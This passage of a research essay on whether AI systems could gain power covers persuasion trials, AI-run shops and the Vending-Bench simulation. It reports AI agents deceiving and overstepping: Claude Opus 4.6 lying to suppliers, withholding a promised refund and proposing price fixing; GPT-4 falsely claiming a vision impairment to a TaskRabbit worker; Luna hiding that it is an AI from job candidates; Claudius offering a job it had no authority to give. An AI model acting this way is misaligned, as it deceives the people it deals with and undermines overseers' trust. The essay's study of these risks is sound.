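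The Swedish registers have the same limitation. They give no reason to assume that the relationship between ability and income stays the same far beyond the human range. If income kept rising by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability, a mind twenty standard deviations above the human average would have an expected income four standard deviations above the mean, which would make it rich but far from able to control the world. But the line could flatten, as it does among top earners in Sweden, or get steeper, as in Finland. At some level of ability, entirely new options might appear, such as inventing a technology that nobody else can understand. Human data also provide no scale for placing an AI system that is superhuman at mathematics but has poor vision.

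These figures are more informative about AI systems that resemble capable people, including systems that come before any superintelligence. For such systems, the figures suggest that somewhat better reasoning gives a modest advantage in gaining office or wealth, limited by scarce positions and the need for other people's consent. This inference needs care because the correlations all come from people whom Swedish law allows to run for parliament and to own or inherit a company. An AI system has fewer routes to a position of its own, but it can work around the clock in thousands of copies.

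The gorilla comparison covers a large enough difference, but it is a single case in which several things changed together: reasoning, language, hands, cooperation and inherited culture. As Vinding noted of chimpanzees, the gap in power also opened long after people had roughly today's mental potential. Anyone who credits the outcome to individual intelligence has to explain that delay, and anyone who credits it to culture has to explain why Gua, a chimpanzee raised alongside a human child, never learned to speak.

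The gorilla case also differs from the present one because people, at least to begin with, decide what accounts, tools and permissions an AI system gets. Gorillas did not design humans, could not test them beforehand, and had no laws or weapons to restrain them. The comparison does show that a species can lose control of its future to another without being attacked, and that physical strength is no protection. But we cannot infer from it how much more intelligent than people a machine would have to be, or whether intelligence would be enough without the cooperation and inherited tools that humans had.

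## How well can AI systems spread ideas and change minds?

Spreading ideas requires only an audience, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week. It is also the easiest form of power to test, because researchers can use randomised trials to measure how much a conversation changes people's minds.

### Conversations about politics

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 language models argue with them about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across the versions tested, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points. They were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same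 model. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

These points measure the average change in agreement across everyone. A ten-point effect could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, so it does not mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides.

People's choice of candidate moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. About six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. That was about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the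 2016 and 2020 campaigns, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger. Roughly a third of the effect in the study lasted more than a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the result may not carry over to a real campaign.

Comparing AI persuasion with advertising is more reliable when one experiment tests both. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) did so on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. A short video of a human advocate raised the share of Americans in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with four AI models raised it by 20.3. A year earlier, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with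 the later paper, found that older Claude models moved opinion about as much as videos did. The newer models were more capable, but they also wrote more than twice as many words per conversation, and the instructions had changed.

### Paid persuaders, champions and canvassers

Earlier comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave contradictory results, which *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes largely to differences in context. In many of these comparisons, the human persuaders also had little reason to try hard.

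*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; first version led by Philipp Schoenegger) compared how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people could persuade quiz takers. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while Claude or a person argued in a chat window for an answer that was wrong about half the time. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a person.

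Those rates include everyone who would have chosen that answer anyway. The comparison with people who took the quiz alone, and got 70.2% right, is more informative:

| Partner | Argued for the right answer | Argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% correct | 55.1% correct |
| Paid person | 78.0% correct | 62.4% correct |

Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly a point with each question. Once a quiz taker had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, whereas people who did the same with a human partner trusted that partner as much as before. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not do significantly better than people overall.

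The human persuaders were much stronger in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The study also included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers who had had a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

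| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. This narrowed the gap between them and the AI a little. In the trials with debaters and members of the public, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had predicted in 2025 that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuasion, though they meant the harder task of getting people to act against their own interests.

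Most of the AI's lead seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The advantage therefore depends on a typed conversation with someone willing to read a lot, and it could be much smaller in a meeting or with a reader who skims. The canvassers were also typing to strangers in a survey, which is not how they usually work.

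### Size, training, prompts and personal details

If persuasiveness simply came with general capability, we could forecast one from the other. The 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues allow a partial test of whether it does, because they varied several factors separately.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 |
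| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | +2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Training on past successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Information about the person | +0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change the person's mind most. At each turn the system wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one this model ranked highest. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about six points to nine. That made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far larger and better at nearly everything else.

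Size did help among models that the researchers had trained in the same way, with each tenfold increase in computing power adding 1.8 points. Among models as their developers released them, computing power had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness, presumably because the developers' later training differed so much. Persuasion is therefore partly a by-product of general capability and partly a skill that can be trained separately and cheaply. A limit on only the largest models would not cover a small model trained to persuade.

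In the experiments Chen and colleagues reported in 2026, persuasiveness also matched general capability only loosely, although they argue that recent gains in capability have made models more persuasive. Claude came first in both experiments and Grok 4 came last overall, even though Grok 4 had scored 50.7% on an expert-level exam, about double the score of a leading OpenAI model from three months earlier. Telling models to use facts raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17 to 20 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11.

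Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given that much of the public worry is about messages tailored to each voter. The models had people's own explanations of their views and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party, but no method of tailoring the messages added as much as a full point. An assistant with years of someone's private conversations would know much more, and these trials didn't measure what difference that would make.

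The trials also didn't include the strongest current models; the newest were from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. If persuasiveness depends on the number of claims a model makes, further gains may be limited, because a reader can only take in so much in fifteen minutes. A more capable system might get around this limit by choosing better whom to talk to and when, but none of these experiments let a model make those choices.

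### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 trials, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. Changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The update that had made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive also lowered its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. With these combinations, the AI made 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate.

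False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to make many claims apparently runs out of good ones and adds false ones.

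Readers do little to correct this inaccuracy. In the trials with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up. A developer could probably make a persuasive model more accurate without reducing its influence much, but won't learn from the audience that the model is making false claims.

### From opinions to actions

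Power usually requires people to act, and an opinion may never lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and e-mail addresses. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not get the most petition signatures, and the two effects had a correlation of only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Telling the model to use facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An AI system may therefore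 be more useful to a movement for mobilising sympathisers than for converting opponents, and a test that only measures opinions would not show this.

Persuasion also increased donations. In the last of the trials against human experts, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p. Both signing and donating were easy, however, since a signature takes a minute and participants had only just received the £1. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

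### From a trial to lasting change

To influence a society, a persuader has to reach people, hold their attention, change what they believe and get them to act on it, and the change has to last. The trials mostly don't test the first two steps, because they pay people to take part.

Suppose a campaign offers a conversation to 100,000 people and 10% accept. If those 10,000 conversations bring five more people in every hundred over to the campaign's side, 500 people change their minds. If 40% of those changes last, the campaign ends up with 200, or one for every 500 people it approached.

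The total effect is the product of these steps, so one low value makes the total small. Chen and colleagues tested acceptance in 2025 by advertising a chat with an AI on Meta's platforms and offering a dollar for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Persistence can also be lower than 40%. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15% of the original. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders.

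| Version of the example | Accept | Change sides | Last | Lasting changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% | 5% | 40% | 200 |
| A persuader twice as good | 10% | 10% | 40% | 400 |
| Acceptance as in the Meta test | 0.9% | 5% | 40% | 18 |
| Persistence as after ten months | 10% | 5% | 15% | 75 |

A small number of persuaded voters can still decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If 200 people switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 400. But a campaign rarely knows in advance where the vote will be that close, and its opponents can use the same models.

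### The price of a vote

Chen and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to persuade one voter:

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost of reaching one person}}{\text{lasting effect per person reached}}$$

A conversation with an unpaid participant recruited through Meta cost $3.68, including advertising and computing. With a lasting effect of five percentage points, that comes to 3.68/0.05, or about $74 per vote. Offering participants a dollar lowered this to $53, and recruiting them on Prolific, a website for paid survey takers, lowered it to $48. The estimated cost per vote for ordinary video advertising was $100.

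The comparison depends heavily on how much of the video's effect is assumed to survive outside a survey. A video works better when people have to watch it in a survey than when it plays before a YouTube clip, so Chen and colleagues asked twelve experts how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. At five cents per viewing, the advertisement then costs 0.05/0.0005 = $100 per vote. With the median answer, it would cost 0.05/0.007, or about $7. The researchers made no such reduction for the chatbot, although people who answer an advertisement may well be harder to persuade than paid survey takers. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%, its cost per vote would rise to between roughly $340 and $530.

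So the published figures don't establish that AI persuasion is cheaper, but they do show that it was hard to scale up. Reaching all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active users in the United States would yield about 5,500 votes, and showing the paid Meta advertisement to half of American adults would yield an estimated 57,000. Models have become more persuasive since then, which lowers the price per vote but doesn't make people more willing to start a conversation with them.

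### An ordinary assistant with a hidden purpose

A company that already runs a popular chatbot does not need to recruit an audience. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once. A subtler change might go unnoticed, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested one in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

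The researchers built their own chatbot and had American voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

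Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects correspond to shifts of roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in the share of people on the side the chatbot argued for.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot had few openings to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18, about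 five times what Velez and colleagues found. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many openings were also no more persuaded than the rest. A passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than an argument, and its effect may also have faded by the final survey.

People exposed to the hidden persuasion also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more users.

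Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier, including an issue on which few people have firm views and payment for at least ten conversations a week. Persuasion was harder because the instructions were deliberately mild, nobody had trained the models to persuade, and eight weeks is short compared with years of daily use. The study covered only one issue, and a chatbot with a general political slant would have more opportunities to persuade, though outsiders could detect the slant more easily by sending it test questions. Few of those opportunities would come from conversations about elections. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about one in ten thousand the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

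Evidence from online forums is weaker. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions and give credit to those who change their minds. The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments earned this credit at three to six times the usual rate. They decided not to publish after the forum's moderators revealed the experiment and an outcry followed. People on that forum have asked for arguments, so the AI accounts could skip the hardest steps, which are reaching people and holding their attention. Some of the accounts also claimed false identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the arguments themselves.

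### More songs than listeners

A system could also flood a platform with material instead of holding conversations. Music streaming provides good data on how much attention such material gets, because services count both uploads and plays. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3% of listening, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), and Deezer classed 85% of those plays in 2025 as fraudulent, which usually means that software played the tracks to collect royalties. If the same proportion holds now, people listening to AI music account for 0.15 to 0.45% of all plays.

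Deezer itself causes part of the gap. By October 2026 it had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), and it plans to let users exclude them from searches too. New songs by unknown human musicians also get few plays, so it would be fairer to compare AI tracks with those than with the whole catalogue. Still, an enormous increase in output has brought a very small audience, and a company that controls recommendations can keep it small. The owner of any platform can limit the audience for political messages in the same way, if it can recognise them and wants to limit them.

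### Persuasion in safety rules

Developers and regulators disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. OpenAI once tracked it as one of four dangerous capabilities and rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticised that rating because it relied mainly on how persuasive raters thought a message was, which is a poor guide to whether it changes minds. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs its tests for severe risks. It said that persuasion did not meet the framework's specific criteria for severe harms and that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society. OpenAI kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations.

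Google DeepMind took the opposite course in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. DeepMind said the change built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

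The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most capable models to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Signing gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's reasons for including manipulation include damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, and its focus is mainly on influence that occurs over many turns of conversation and that people can't reasonably detect. OpenAI signed the code, agreeing to assess for European regulators a risk it had dropped from its own framework three months earlier.

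A test for any of these rules has to measure what the rule covers. To save money, some developers and researchers test persuasion on a model playing a voter instead of on people. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), nearly every model tested changed the opinion of OpenAI's o4-mini more than half the time, which is weak evidence of how well they persuade people. Tests on people that measure only opinions are also a poor guide to whether a model has reached DeepMind's threshold, which covers behaviour.

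Eight weeks of hidden persuasion achieved little in the field experiment, so OpenAI's decision looks more reasonable for the general public than for high-stakes decision-makers, the other group the EU code names. Most people in the experiment were protected because the AI had few chances to persuade them and they paid attention only briefly. That would protect a minister or chief executive much less if they worked through policy questions with an AI system, because they would raise the relevant subjects every day and read long answers on purpose. Changing one of their decisions could also matter more than changing thousands of people's opinions. All of these trials tested members of the public.

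## Can AI systems organise people, use incentives and run enterprises?

To test whether an AI agent can organise or pay people, researchers first have to give it resources and authority, such as a budget and staff to instruct. Since 2025 several have done so, using small sums of money and keeping people close by to step in. Most of these experiments are single cases with no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence than the persuasion trials, but their reports describe in some detail what goes wrong.

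### A refrigerator and an iPad

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office messaging program. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, did the physical work for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, but nobody told the agent this.

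Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused to sell anything harmful, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius did not take up the offer and said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and for a while it told people to pay into an account that did not exist. Staff repeatedly persuaded it to give discounts. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

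Such concessions don't have to be common to ruin a shop. Suppose it earns $1 on an ordinary sale and loses $50 whenever someone talks it out of a metal cube. If a share *p* of requests ends in a giveaway, the average profit per request is

$$(1-p)\times 1 - p \times 50$$

which is positive only if *p* is below 1/51, or about 2%. An agent that treated 97% of its customers sensibly would still go broke. In practice *p* also tends to rise, because customers who find a trick that works repeat it.

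Phase two, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius also got a customer database, a proper web browser, a display of what each item had cost, and payment links so it could collect money before ordering. A human still had to approve every purchase. Shops also opened in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a rule that made the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, named Seymour Cash and given the role of chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it granted about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credit. Both agents ran on the same model and shared its weaknesses, so the chief executive approved much of what the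 first agent proposed. A third agent, which only designed and sold merchandise, did better, perhaps because it had a separate job.

Many of the remaining failures involved authority. Claudius had no permission to hire, but it offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed, without evidence, to be voting on behalf of a whole department, and Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir had been elected chief executive. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract to supply onions in January at a fixed price, until someone mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

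Anthropic then lent the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Among other methods, they used a forged document in which the company's board suspended the chief executive's powers, and the agents accepted it. The better results in the office may therefore be partly due to less demanding customers. Anthropic notes that its staff had grown tired of pressing for deals.

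### A lease and a payroll

In April 2026 Andon Labs went on to open a real gift shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras.

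By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. At that rate the remaining money would run out in under eight months, well before the end of the lease. SFGate's reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. He had to buy his root beer from Luna by telephone while a human clerk stood at the counter.

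In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but lost track of it. It had given the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing more until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

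Accounts differ on how far Luna runs the shop. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's name, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. SFGate's reporter thought people had to rubber-stamp everything. Felix Carson, the clerk, told *IEEE Spectrum* that he almost felt he was running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Still, he calls Luna a decent manager and likes its flexibility about time off.

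Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs in the café's first week, although the kitchen had no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff expected them to explode. Willison also relays that Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame.

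In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose in the San Francisco shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs, which has since opened a waiting list for the software behind its businesses. That suspicion is reasonable, and it extends to the failures, because mistakes such as a café ordering eggs it can't cook get more press than routine orders done correctly. The anecdotes are good evidence that these mistakes happen but poor evidence of how often, so the bank balance is more informative.

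### Vending-Bench

Before Project Vend began, Andon Labs had built Vending-Bench, a simulation that can be run many times to average out luck, which is impractical with a real shop. Axel Backlund and Petersson published it in February 2025. An agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and runs a simulated vending machine by e-mailing suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, against $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model had runs that collapsed, often because the agent misread a delivery date and never recovered. In one of them, Claude treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

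A harder version followed in November 2025. It covers a simulated year, and some of its suppliers overcharge or go out of business.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $1,473 |
| Grok 4 | $1,999 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3,839 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $4,967 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $8,018 |

Only the model changes here, unlike in the real shops, so the rise is fairly clean evidence that newer models run this business better. But Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly eight times what Claude Opus 4.6 made.

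Claudius had given too much away, whereas Opus 4.6 cheated. Opus 4.6 had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise the balance. It promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, lied to suppliers about its dealings with their competitors, and, in a version with several competing machines, proposed that they all fix their prices. The simulation mostly let it profit from this, because simulated customers can't sue or warn their neighbours. We don't know how such a business would do in a real town, where customers could do both.

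### A fundraiser and an evening in the park

AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives several agents a computer each and a shared chat room, sets them a goal and streams their work to the public. In April 2025 it asked four agents to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. Working a few hours a day for 30 days, they set up a fundraising page and a social media account and raised about $2,000, most of it for Helen Keller International. Viewers could write to the agents in the chat, and both helped and distracted them. Many of the donors presumably knew about the experiment before they saw the appeal, in which case part of the money was due to the novelty of AI fundraisers.

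The next goal was to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. The agents spent much of their time on things they had made up, including a budget and a mailing list of 93 people. They eventually chose a public park in San Francisco, which was free, and a volunteer agreed to host the evening. Twenty-three people came in June 2025. This was organising in the full sense, because people went to a set place at a set time that software had arranged. But they had very little to lose by coming, and curious people in San Francisco are about the easiest audience for an AI agent to attract.

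In late 2025, Claude agents in the village sent about 300 unsolicited e-mails to charities and games journalists over two weeks, most of which contained factual errors. On Christmas Day, an agent whose goal was to perform acts of kindness sent an effusive thank-you message to the programmer Rob Pike, who was furious. Sage then told the agents to stop sending unsolicited e-mail. An agent can easily contact any number of strangers, but people are less likely to answer one with a reputation for spam.

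### Agents that pay people

The best-known case of an AI system hiring a person dates from 2023, and many retellings overstate it. Before GPT-4 was released, researchers at the organisation now called METR tested whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. A worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, asked whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website on the model's behalf. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model would deceive someone to get a task done, but it provides hardly any evidence that the model could hire someone by itself.

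In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened, where AI agents can hire people for errands. Tens of thousands of people offered their services within days. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, signed up and found mostly publicity for AI start-ups, such as a job delivering flowers to Anthropic that turned out to be an advertisement. The number of sign-ups shows that many people are willing to work for an agent, but not how many jobs were completed.

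AI agents have hired staff for Andon Labs' businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the advertisement, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. The people it chose turned up and did the work. Luna's hiring went less smoothly. Luna did not disclose that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would put candidates off, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that the agent also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake.

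In all these cases, someone other than the AI provided the incentive. Luna's staff have contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. That protection is sensible, but it changes what the experiment measures. A wage motivates people only if they expect to receive it, and Luna's staff expect it from a company with a bank account and a legal duty to pay. Carson can ignore Luna's requests at little risk because Luna can't dismiss him without the company. These shops therefore test whether an agent can select and direct people using a company's authority, which it can do to some extent.

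### Bargains and alliances

Meta's CICERO (2022) was the first AI system to play the board game *Diplomacy* at the level of good human players. In the game, seven players control the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and their promises are not binding. CICERO used the board and the conversation to predict what each of the other players would do, chose a plan for itself and its likely partners, and used a fairly small language model to write messages that fitted the plan. In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, it scored 25.8% on average, about twice their average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

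Winning a game that requires allies does not necessarily show power over others. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen games of Diplomacy between people and the AI system CICERO. They found that CICERO won through better tactics, although it was worse than the human players at persuading and deceiving. It moved its armies so well that it could win with middling negotiation.

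Later general models could play the game without having been trained for it. When the writer Alex Duffy set them against one another in 2025, OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by betrayal. In one game, Claude Opus 4 left an alliance after o3 helped persuade it with the offer of a four-way draw, which the rules don't allow. Opus was later eliminated. It showed much the same weakness as Claudius, in that it was agreeable and took a friendly proposal at face value.

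The best evidence involving real goods comes from Project Deal, the last of three trials in *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). Sixty-nine Anthropic employees each got $100 and told a Claude agent what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then negotiated with each other without consulting the employees, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each person's agent to use Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Agents using Opus, the stronger model, got better prices. Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference, and people with the weaker agent did not notice that they had done worse.

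Unlike the shops, this experiment compared two levels of capability with the same money and in the same market. The more capable agents gained a few dollars more per item. The participants were colleagues who had all agreed to let software trade for them, and the same advantage would add up over thousands of transactions. An agent can also gain an advantage through speed rather than skill. In a simulated market that Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, buying agents tended to take the first offer they received, so quick sellers did far better than good ones.

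### Doing the job and getting the job

Businesses will care more about whether an agent can do paid work than whether it can run a café. For OpenAI's GDPval (2025), professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched or beat the expert 12% of the time, GPT-5 39% and Claude Opus 4.1 48%. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 83%.

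AI systems do far worse on the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, including product animations, architectural plans and small games. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025, a month after GDPval appeared, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects, and the best score in early 2026 was still only about 4%. Most failures were due to poor quality, missing parts or damaged files. Besides applying a different standard, the two tests use different kinds of work. GDPval consists more of documents and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects often require several programs and visual judgement. The early 2026 scores are also old for this field and shouldn't be used to judge what December's models can do.

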